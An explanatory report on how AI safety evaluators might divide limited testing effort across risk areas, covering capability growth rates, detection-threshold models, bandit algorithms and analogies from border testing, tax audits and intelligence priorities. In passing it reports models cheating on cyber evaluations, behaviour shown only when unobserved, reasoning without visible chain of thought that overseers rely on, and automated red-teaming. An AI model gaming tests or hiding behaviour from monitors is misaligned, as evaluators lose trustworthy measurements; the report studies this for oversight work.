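| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
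| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. They also describe uncertainty about the average, which is narrower than the disagreement between individual experts. When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Picking three at random would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

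An evaluator could not use these figures directly as a budget. The survey puts weapons and cyberattacks into a single risk, so it cannot show how to weigh biology against cyber. The "dangerous capabilities" category overlaps with both and also includes persuasion. A team mostly cannot find competitive dynamics or power centralisation by testing a model. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. They warn that their panel may be more worried than experts in general and less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

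If an evaluator used the five catastrophic percentages as weights anyway, with equally good tests and the same average effort per area as in the 10-unit example, an equal split would achieve 99% of what the best split would. Average expert opinion, taken at face value, therefore gives little reason to divide effort very unevenly. Differences in how well tests work, or in whether anyone would act on the results, could easily matter more.

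That average hides the disagreement that matters most for a budget. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed most over how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. Someone who weighted three risks at 100, 10 and 1 would put 88% of the effort into the first, while someone who weighted them equally would put a third into it.

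## What happens to a fixed division when some capabilities grow faster than others?

A fixed division goes out of date when one danger grows faster than the rest, so an evaluator who judged every danger correctly in January could still have the wrong division by June. If all three dangers in the earlier example became eight times as serious, the best division would stay the same, because it depends only on how serious they are relative to one another.

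### Growth rates in different areas

The usual measure of growth is a model's time horizon. Evaluators estimate how long each of a large set of tasks takes a skilled person, run the model on them, and fit a curve relating success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long an agent works on them, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

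A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 if the horizon doubles every eight months and 8 if it doubles every four. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so revising the estimated doubling time by a few months can disrupt a plan.

Evaluators have made several such revisions. METR (2026) enlarged its software test set from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster recent growth than it had before. In cyber, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) put the doubling time at roughly eight months in December, and AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months by February. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested hacking ability with the help of ten security professionals and also found that growth had sped up, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six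 months, safety researchers find*.

| Skill and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | METR |
| Software, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR |
| Software, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | METR |
| Cyber, 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months | 2.8 times | D'Cruz and colleagues |
| Cyber, late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | AISI |
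| Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | The Decoder |
| Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | The Decoder |

The next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even the 4.7-month trend. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate also comes from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. If the 60% steeper growth that AISI measured at 50 million tokens applied to the whole period, the doubling time would be about three months, or about 17-fold growth per year.

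The growth rates are more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The evidence is most limited for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and AISI's cyber set had only six tasks that long.

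Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two areas with the same doubling time may be progressing at different speeds if one of them is in a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

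Progress in biology is even harder to compare because it is measured in different units. D'Cruz and colleagues scored models against PhD-level experts on open-ended questions. The best biology score went from about 40% below the experts in 2022 to about 60% above them in 2025. The experts scored 38%, so even a perfect score would be only 2.6 times theirs, and scores cannot keep doubling. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests, which also cannot exceed 100%, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

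Nobody can tell from published figures whether hacking ability has grown faster than biological ability. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who moved effort towards the steepest curve would favour cyber partly because cyber ability is measured best.

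Measuring capabilities is becoming more difficult even in software. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Evaluators who are short of people to build tests cannot yet rely on models to build them.

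### Why a finely tuned split ages badly

In the three-area example, finding the dangers was worth 8, 4 and 2, and the best split of 10 units was about 5.6, 3.3 and 1.0. Suppose the value of finding the third danger rises from 2 to 16 during the year. This would happen if the length of tasks a model can complete doubled every four months and the value rose in proportion. The old split would then yield 13.3, or 69% of the achievable 19.2. An equal split, which was worse in January, would yield 17.7, or 92%.

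The tuned split has an 82% chance of finding the first danger, 63% for the second and 26% for the third. It did well in January because it left the third danger mostly unexamined, which was then the smallest but is now the largest. The equal split has a 63% chance of finding each danger. It doesn't depend on estimates of the weights, so errors in those estimates don't affect it.

| Value of the three dangers | Old best split, % of new best | Equal split, % of new best |
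|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2 (no change) | 100% | 92% |
| 8, 4, 4 | 97% | 97% |
| 8, 4, 16 | 69% | 92% |
| 64, 4, 2 | 91% | 73% |

The two plans perform equally well once the third danger has doubled relative to the others. If it doubles every four months while the others stay constant, the plan tuned in January is better only until May. If the others also grow, but double every eight months, the third takes eight months to double relative to them, so the tuned plan stays better until September.

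All this assumes that the growth comes where testing is light. If the largest danger grows eightfold instead, as in the last row of the table, the tuned split keeps 91% of the best yield and the equal split keeps only 73%. The cyber jump of 2026 was closer to this case because it came in a heavily tested area, so a plan that had concentrated on cyber would still have worked well after the jump.

For an equal split to beat the tuned one, the dangers must also start fairly close together. With dangers worth 100, 10 and 1, the tuned split puts nothing into the third area. If the third danger grows eightfold, the tuned split still achieves more than 99% of the best yield, compared with 78% for an equal split. The third danger would have to grow about 42-fold before the equal split did better. An evaluator who is confident that one risk dwarfs the others therefore has little reason to worry about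 a year of uneven growth, but the expert surveys give little support for such confidence.

Tests may become less effective as models improve, which also changes the calculation. D'Cruz and colleagues found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. Suppose the third danger jumps to 16 and its tests also become a third as effective per unit of effort. The best possible yield falls from 19.2 to 13.0, and the old split yields 10.6. Moving effort would recover 2.4, but the decline in the tests has lowered the best possible yield by 6.2. In that situation the evaluator should look at the quality of the tests before the division of effort.

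An equal split also loses its advantage if the third area has no working test. Task length is a poor measure of the value of finding a danger. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long may be no more dangerous if criminals still lack something else they need, or far more dangerous if it can now finish a whole attack.

Evaluators can plan for some growth. In the example, each time one danger doubles relative to the other two, its best share rises by 1.5 units and each of the others falls by about 0.8. If that doubling takes eight months, the evaluator could announce in January that the area's share will rise by 1.5 units every eight months. Specialists would know what to expect, as they do with a fixed share, and the split would follow the trend.

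Such a schedule depends on an accurate forecast. Anyone who used the December 2025 estimate that cyber capability was doubling every eight months would have planned for it to grow 2.8 times in 2026, but the estimate made two months later implied 5.9 times. The pace of AI development can also change within a budget year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an assessment in which METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the building of its successors. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. If a capability that had been doubling every eight months began to improve twice as fast, it would grow 8 times in a year instead of 2.8.

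One narrow ability is already years ahead of its forecast. Researchers measured the longest problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT), which overseers often rely on reading. With data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the limit of the test set, but even its low end of 8 minutes exceeds the 2028 forecast.

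Capability growth in one area may also spread to another. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. If better coding raises the danger in biology as well as in cyber, the weights for both areas rise, and the best split moves less than one would expect from the cyber figures alone.

### How tests can miss a threshold

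The search model assumes that an area contains one danger, which testing either finds or misses. But capabilities come in degrees, and an evaluator usually wants to know how capable an AI model is and whether it has crossed a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of that problem.

They place danger on a single scale. A model has some true level of danger, and any test for a higher level fails automatically. The tests for each level u have a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which they detect danger at that level. A sensitivity of 0.5 gives the tests covering one full level a 39% chance of detecting something, and a sensitivity of 2 gives them 86%. The evaluator reports the highest level that any test detects, written ŷ. The probability that this result is no higher than ŷ is

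F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from ŷ to the true level. It adds up the sensitivity of all the tests that could have shown a higher level, and F is the chance that every one of them missed. This is the search curve again, with accumulated sensitivity in place of effort times effectiveness.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a scale that ends at 10 and a threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The reported figures fit sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. If sensitivity stays at 0.5, the chance that the tests still haven't detected that a model has crossed the threshold by the time it reaches level 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%, matching the reported "just under 0.1". The calculated average lags also match those reported.

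Then they suppose that the evaluators never built good tests for the upper part of the scale, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weaker set, the accumulated sensitivity above the threshold is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and exp(−0.9) is 41%.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Under 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
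| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 levels |

The average lag of the weaker set falls from 1.5 to 1.27 levels even though the tests have become much worse. This is because the average covers only detected crossings, and with few tests at higher levels, most detections come early. An organisation that judged its testing by how late its past warnings came would think its testing had improved, even though it was missing two crossings in five.

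The position of the threshold matters as much as the tests. If it lies well above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% for both sets of tests. Reversing the arrangement, with weak tests up to level 6 and strong ones above, restores a good chance of eventual detection but adds about one level to the lag. It also gives the evaluator little sign, as capabilities grow, that the threshold is getting close.

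Bova and colleagues conclude that an evaluator with a fixed budget per period should balance it between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe danger. An evaluator who concentrates on the frontier extrapolates from estimates that are already too low, and the error accumulates. One who tests only for more severe danger may detect nothing for years, decide that the danger is remote and cut the funding. They also find that delay is expensive, because an evaluator who starts late must build more tests in less time and knows less about where to aim them.

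The model by Bova and colleagues can also be used to calculate how faster progress affects a fixed budget. They assume that each stretch of the scale takes about the same resources to cover. If danger starts to rise by two levels per period instead of one, the same budget has to cover twice as much of the scale, and sensitivity halves. For the weaker set with even coverage, sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to 29%, even though the budget is unchanged and the tests are run correctly.

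This model divides tests among levels of severity for a single kind of danger, so it gives no reason to prefer cyber to biology. To compare them, an evaluator would need a separate scale for each area and a judgement about how bad each missed crossing would be, which brings back the problem of weights. Bova and colleagues list a version with several related measures of danger as an open question.

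The numbers are also illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered published tests by METR and Apollo Research but found it hard to infer real sensitivities from them. They assume that a test never signals danger by mistake. This is doubtful for agents, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut may pass a test without having the ability it tests for.

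### When the budget cuts off the hardest tests

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used METR's results to estimate how the cost of running a test rises with difficulty. After allowing for the lower cost of failed attempts, Bova found that doubling the time a task takes a person roughly doubled the cost of running a model on it. AISI later found a similar pattern in token use. The tokens needed for a task rise with its length to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2.

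Bova defines a full evaluation as one that covers every difficulty from tasks the model passes 90% of the time to tasks it passes 10% of the time. As models improve, that range shifts to longer tasks, which raises the cost. If the horizon doubles every four months, a full evaluation costs 8 times as much after a year on Bova's figure, or a little over 4 times as much at the low end of AISI's range. Falling token prices may offset some of this increase. Without that offset, a fixed budget that covers a full evaluation in January covers only an eighth to a quarter of one the following January.

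The effect of such a shortfall depends on which tasks the evaluator cuts. Bova assumes that the evaluator drops the hardest ones first. These account for most of the cost, so halving the budget removes only about the last doubling of task length, and cutting it to an eighth removes about the last three doublings. The evaluation still contains plenty of tasks, and most of its results look normal.

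Bova then simulated evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. The capability threshold was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours of human work. In each run, a computer drew a set of tasks within the budget and simulated the model's successes and failures. Bova compared two ways of reaching a verdict from the results.

The first method resembles common practice. It adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, and sets the threshold at the score that a model with the chosen horizon would get on the full set of tasks. When the budget is too small to include the hardest tasks, models can't earn points on them, so a model that has reached the chosen horizon may still score below the threshold. In the simulations, this method worked well only with close to a full budget. As the budget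 shrank, detection came later and the chance of no detection by 2030 rose.

The second method fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task difficulty, and finds the difficulty at which that chance is 50%. METR calculates time horizons this way. The curve can extend beyond the hardest task in the set, so the evaluator can estimate a long horizon from shorter tasks. Bova found that this method detected the crossing at about the right time even under large budget cuts, without the lags of the weighted score.

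However, the simulation favored the logistic method because it generated successes from a logistic curve with a fixed slope, the same shape the method assumes. Real models are less regular. Bova found that the slopes in METR's data varied considerably, and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length.

The method also requires the model to fail some tasks. In AISI's cyber set, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the low token cap. Those results show that its horizon is long, but not at what task length its success rate would start to fall. In May 2026 METR marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Bova's threshold is 18 times that long. Fitting a better curve can make up for some missing hard tasks, but the evaluator still has to pay for a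 few that the model might fail.

That remedy suits cyber and software, where evaluators can order tasks by how long they take people. In biology, results are often scores against experts or the share of questions answered correctly, much like the scores that went wrong in the simulation. A biology team that has to drop its hardest tests may therefore be slower to notice a crossing than a cyber team that makes the same cut.

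## Does it work better to let past results steer the effort?

An evaluator could move effort during the year towards the areas where recent tests have found the most, instead of fixing each area's share in January. This approach, known as results-steered allocation, requires no forecast of which capability will grow. However, results come only from areas that somebody is testing, so some effort has to go to exploration, which means testing areas where little is expected to learn whether that expectation is right.

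Mathematicians study the trade-off as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has a limited number of plays. If the gambler always plays the machine with the best record so far, they may never return to a better machine that started badly. But each play used to check a poor machine leaves one fewer for a good one.

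### A rule for choosing the next test

A common solution is to score each option by the best payoff it could plausibly have, its upper confidence bound. Applied to risk areas, one standard version works like this:

1. Run one test in every area.
2. For each area, work out the average payoff so far, such as the share of tests that found a problem.
3. Add a bonus of √(2·ln t / n), where t is the number of tests so far in all areas and n is the number in this one.
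4. Run the next test in the area with the highest total, and return to step 2.

| Area | Tests | Problems found | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Biology | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.48 |

In this invented example, the next test goes to manipulation. Cyber has a much better record, but five tests reveal very little about manipulation. If seven more manipulation tests find nothing, the manipulation score drops to 0.92 and the next test goes to cyber.

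The rule fits AI testing imperfectly. It counts a problem found in cybersecurity the same as one found in biology unless the evaluator first assigns a value to each, which brings back the difficulty of choosing weights. It also assumes that a slot machine pays out as well on the hundredth play as on the first, whereas finding the same weakness again in testing is worth little.

### Forgetting old results

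The basic rule also assumes that the rate at which tests find problems never changes. Suppose 100 manipulation tests on earlier models found two problems, and a new model then fails half of such tests. After ten tests on the new model find five more problems, the average over all 110 tests is only 6%. An average over the latest 20 would be about 25%.

The usual remedy is therefore to discard old results or give them less weight. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) describes a version of the rule that calculates both the average and the bonus from a sliding window of recent results. As an area's old tests drop out of the window, its bonus rises again, so the rule returns to areas it had stopped choosing. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, analyse this method and two others, one that discards all past results at regular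 intervals and one that gives older results less weight. They measure each by its regret, the gap between its total reward and the total someone would get by always knowing the best option. In the worst case, regret grows at the slowest possible rate under all three.

How long to keep past results depends on how fast the payoffs change. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) limit the total change in payoffs over T plays to a "variation budget" V, which can be spread out as steady drift or used in sudden jumps. They show that the best achievable worst-case regret grows in proportion to V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so the loss per play grows with the cube root of V/T. Their method discards past results and restarts at intervals proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). If payoffs change eight times as fast, the method should keep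 results for only a quarter as long, and the loss per play doubles.

So steering by results still works when capabilities change faster, but less well. An evaluator also has to guess V in advance. And these guarantees apply over many plays, while an organisation that moves staff once a month makes only twelve such decisions a year.

### COVID-19 tests at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists with far fewer COVID-19 tests than visitors. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes Eva, a bandit system that Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed with the Greek government and ran from 6 August to 30 October. Each day Eva selected travellers to test, using recent test results and forms that travellers had filled in at least a day before they arrived. In the peak months it allocated about 5,400 tests a day across 40 ports of entry,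 covering roughly 17% of arrivals.

Only about two travellers in a thousand were infected, so the share of positive tests from each country was a worse estimate of its infection rate than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva instead blended each country's rate with the average for all countries, giving the country's own rate more weight the more tests it had. Suppose the average is 0.2% and counts for as much as 300 tests. A country with one positive in 50 tests then gets an estimate of 0.46%, compared with its raw rate of 2%. Eva used only the last two weeks of results, because older ones were of little use for estimating current infections.

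Eva used some of its tests for exploration. Bastani and colleagues explain that if it had tested only the highest-risk travellers, within days it would have had no recent data on moderate-risk countries and would have missed a surge there. Some Greek officials at first thought the exploratory tests were wasteful, but charts of how uncertain each country's estimate was helped show why they were needed.

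| Alternative policy | Eva's advantage, August–September | Eva's advantage, off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 times as many infections found | 1.36 times |
| Testing by the home country's public infection data | 1.25 to 1.45 times | 1.09 to 1.14 times |

These figures are estimates, because Greece used only Eva and the researchers calculated what other policies would have found with the same number of tests. At its best, Eva may have found up to four times as many infections as random testing would have, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The comparison with public data is more relevant to AI, because both policies in that comparison target risk and Eva's whole advantage came from learning from its own recent tests.

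But Greece had conditions that AI evaluators mostly lack. Results came back within 48 hours, every positive test meant the same thing, and any swab could be used on a traveller from any country. A biology specialist can't switch to testing hacking skill the next day, and the public had to wait six months for the results of the laboratory trial with novices.

Even with a delay of only two days, a simple bandit would have kept assigning tests to an uncertain country until the first results arrived, perhaps thousands more than it needed. Eva avoided this by lowering its uncertainty estimate for a country as soon as it assigned a test there. An AI evaluator with a trial under way should likewise count the information it expects from that trial before paying for more.

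### Workplace inspections and tax audits

Inspectors sometimes find problems that their inspections do not prevent. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) distinguished finding problems from preventing them in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA had assigned some inspections at random among dangerous workplaces, so the researchers could compare similar sites with and without an inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

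They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had chosen workplaces in other ways. It could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. Past results were therefore a good guide, even though they measured harm rather than the benefit of an inspection. This may not be true for AI, where a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. The study was possible only because OSHA had assigned some inspections at random.

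Tax authorities have a further reason to choose some cases at random. The US Internal Revenue Service wants to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both, using a simulation that replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year in the simulation, a program chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

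| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average bias in the national estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Highest predicted, with some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much money as random audits, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. They differed much more in what their results showed about people who weren't audited. The first method concentrated on people likely to owe a lot, so its estimate for the whole population was off by about a sixth.

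Henderson and colleagues designed Adaptive Bin Sampling to remove this bias. It groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws more often from the high-risk groups, but every return keeps a known chance of selection. A return with a 1% chance counts ten times as much in the estimate as one with a 10% chance. This makes the estimate less stable, because a few unlikely picks carry great weight. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with about 10% for the method that added some random picks. The tax service needs an estimate that is right on average, so it has reason to accept the wider spread. An AI evaluator who wants the most accurate picture of this year's models might prefer the simpler method.

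The upper confidence bound did no better than the method with no deliberate exploration. One reason may be that the rule treats noise in the results as uncertainty that more audits would reduce. Results for rich taxpayers varied widely, so the rule kept selecting them for audits without recovering more money. A risk area with erratic test results could absorb effort in the same way. The method without deliberate exploration probably also did well because the data were so varied that it explored by accident. Henderson and colleagues warn that this may fail with a larger population.

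### Finding problems where one looks

When past results steer testing, the most serious failure is a loop in which an organisation finds problems where it looks and then looks there more. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) use an urn of coloured balls as a model to explain how this happens.

Each ball's colour stands for a district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The police discover more crimes in the districts they patrol more, so those districts get still more patrols.

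If two districts have the same crime rate and start with one ball each, the first few discoveries are a matter of luck, but they influence where later patrols go. In the long run, one district's share of the patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If one district has slightly more crime, its share eventually approaches 100%, although someone who knew the true rates would have sent it only slightly more patrols.

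The correction is to give discovered crimes less weight in districts that police patrol more. If a district gets 80% of the patrols, the police count only 20% of the crimes they discover there, and 80% of those they discover in the other district. The extra patrols and the lower counting rate then cancel out. If the districts' crime rates are in a ratio of three to two, patrols settle at 60% and 40%. Including crimes that residents report also weakens the feedback loop, but Ensign and colleagues show that this alone doesn't remove it.

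An AI evaluator can make a similar correction by counting problems found per unit of effort instead of total problems found. The upper confidence bound rule already does this because it uses averages. But an average goes out of date once testing stops, so an area that looked safe in January still needs some tests in June. Guaranteeing every area a minimum amount of testing is one way to provide them. Outside reports serve the same purpose as residents' calls, since users, companies and security researchers may notice a harm in an area that evaluators have neglected, as users did with flattery in ChatGPT.

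Ease of measurement can also start the loop, because testers will record more problems in an area with many automated tests, such as cyber, than in one where a single result takes months.

### A simulated regulator with too many reports

No published study has tested, in a real organisation, using past results to divide effort among AI risk areas. The closest is a simulation in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025), which models an authority that handles reports of AI risks rather than one that runs tests. In the simulation, the authority receives an average of 25 reports a month from the public, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and five from experts, but can handle only half the work they involve.

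Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months. The first-come policy takes reports in order of arrival, and the random policy picks them by chance. The priority-first policy ranks reports by a score that combines potential damage with how easily people could run into or exploit the problem. The last uses the same score but also favours a spread of risk types.

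| Policy | Mean potential damage per report handled | Mean cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Priority-first seems to beat the diverse policy by 22%, but it takes on reports that need more work and so handles fewer of them. For the same amount of work, its lead is only about 6% (last column, the second divided by the third). In this model, covering many kinds of risk reduces performance very little.

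Much of the rest follows from the assumptions. A policy that ranks reports by potential damage will handle more damaging ones. The settings also make an average expert report at least ten times as damaging as one from the public, so priority-first favours experts. The small gap between random and first-come probably means nothing, since a few enormous values dominate the averages.

A second part of the simulation adds feedback. Sources send more reports when the authority handles a large share of them, and fewer when it doesn't. Under policies that favour experts, security and alignment problems became rarer, while problems with user experience and harmful content came back. This result was also built in, because the equations make every neglected risk recover by a set amount each month, and only members of the public report user experience and harmful content problems. The simulation shows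 how such a feedback loop could develop, but not how strong it would be in practice.

The researchers also applied their policies to 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. This confirmed that the ranking puts high-scoring cases first, but it couldn't show that doing so reduces harm, because they used an automated toxicity score instead of measuring actual damage.

### Steering tests within a risk area

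Results can steer effort more easily within a single risk area, where the tests share a scale and staff don't have to change areas. For example, as a test is repeated, AISI's optstop tool calculates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the repeats when that range is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points, or when more data no longer narrows it.

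Pilditch tried letting past results steer the effort in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. This would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts while changing scores by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. The savings were smallest for middling scores, where results vary most. They would also be smaller for expensive agent tasks, because evaluators seldom repeat those ten times, though AISI points out that cutting even a few long runs can save a lot.

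Stopping early is risky when successes are rare. A model that has failed 100 times in a row looks predictable, but a success on the next attempt could be the most important result of the evaluation. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore waits for a range one-fifth as wide before stopping. Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

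However, that trial switched the safeguard on when the estimate was below 10%, rather than the normal 1%. The mistaken early estimate was 2.7%, so the safeguard might not have started in time at the normal setting. An evaluator looking for rare abilities would be wise to raise the setting.

Automated red-teaming, in which one AI model writes attacks on another, can also use past results to divide its attempts among kinds of harm. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps a grid with risk categories along one side and styles of attack along the other, and stores the most effective attack found so far in each cell. It then directs more of its new attempts at the cells with the weakest attacks. This is nearly the opposite of testing most where problems have already turned up, and it protects against the policing loop. But it may use many attempts on cells where the model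 really is safe. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, the study of the airline-booking agent, weighted scenarios by impact instead, which suits a small budget better as long as the weights are right.

### Too few results to learn from

All these methods rely on differences between results, but tests for the worst risks may show no differences. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests in each of three areas and finds no catastrophic behaviour. Every average is zero, so the upper confidence bound rule depends only on the bonuses and always selects the area with the fewest tests. It therefore divides effort equally, regardless of how dangerous each area is.

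Forgetting old results makes rare harmful behaviour even harder to detect. If a behaviour becomes a hundred times as common, rising from one run in a million to one in 10,000, an evaluator still needs about 30,000 runs within the window for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A window short enough to follow changing capabilities may never include that many runs. Wei and Srivastava adapt their rules to payoffs that are occasionally enormous, but the rules can't adjust to such a payoff before one has occurred.

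Evaluators can give a bandit algorithm more information by scoring progress towards a dangerous ability. AISI, for example, counts the steps a model completes in a simulated attack, and a rule that used these counts would have moved effort towards cyber before any model finished an attack. This works where a serious attack breaks down into stages that a test can score. There may be no such stages for a behaviour that appears suddenly, or that a model shows only when its input gives no sign that it is being watched. The evaluator then has to rely on expert judgement to decide how much effort the risk deserves.

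## How do intelligence agencies move effort when threats change?

When there are too few test results to guide the decision, somebody has to judge how much effort each danger deserves. Intelligence agencies have made such judgements for decades, with too few linguists, satellites and analysts to cover every possible subject. The United States ranks intelligence topics in a formal list, which its intelligence chief can change at any time. Moving people and money takes much longer, and the largest moves have come after an attack.

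### From a ranked list to a day's work

The list is called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes it as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. *Reducing Uncertainty* (Fingar, 2009), a lecture by a former official who ran the framework, describes a grid with about 280 countries, groups and other international actors along one side and 32 topics along the other. Each of the roughly 9,100 cells can receive a priority. Chemical weapons in one country, for example, would be a single cell.

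The current rules are in ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in January 2021. They work roughly like this:

1. Cabinet secretaries and the heads of intelligence agencies state what they need to know.
2. A senior expert on each topic settles competing claims and recommends priorities.
3. The President and the national security adviser choose the top tier, and the Director of National Intelligence approves the list.
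4. Collectors and analysts label their requests and work plans with codes from the grid.
5. Finished reports go into a shared library, where ODNI can compare what agencies produced with what the list asked for. The Director reports the result to the President every year.

The codes connect the list to how people spend their time. If two offices want the same satellite on the same afternoon, whoever schedules it can see from the codes which request has the higher priority. Fingar said that many analysts were reluctant to write up useful findings partly because a reviewer might ask why they were spending time on low-priority issues.

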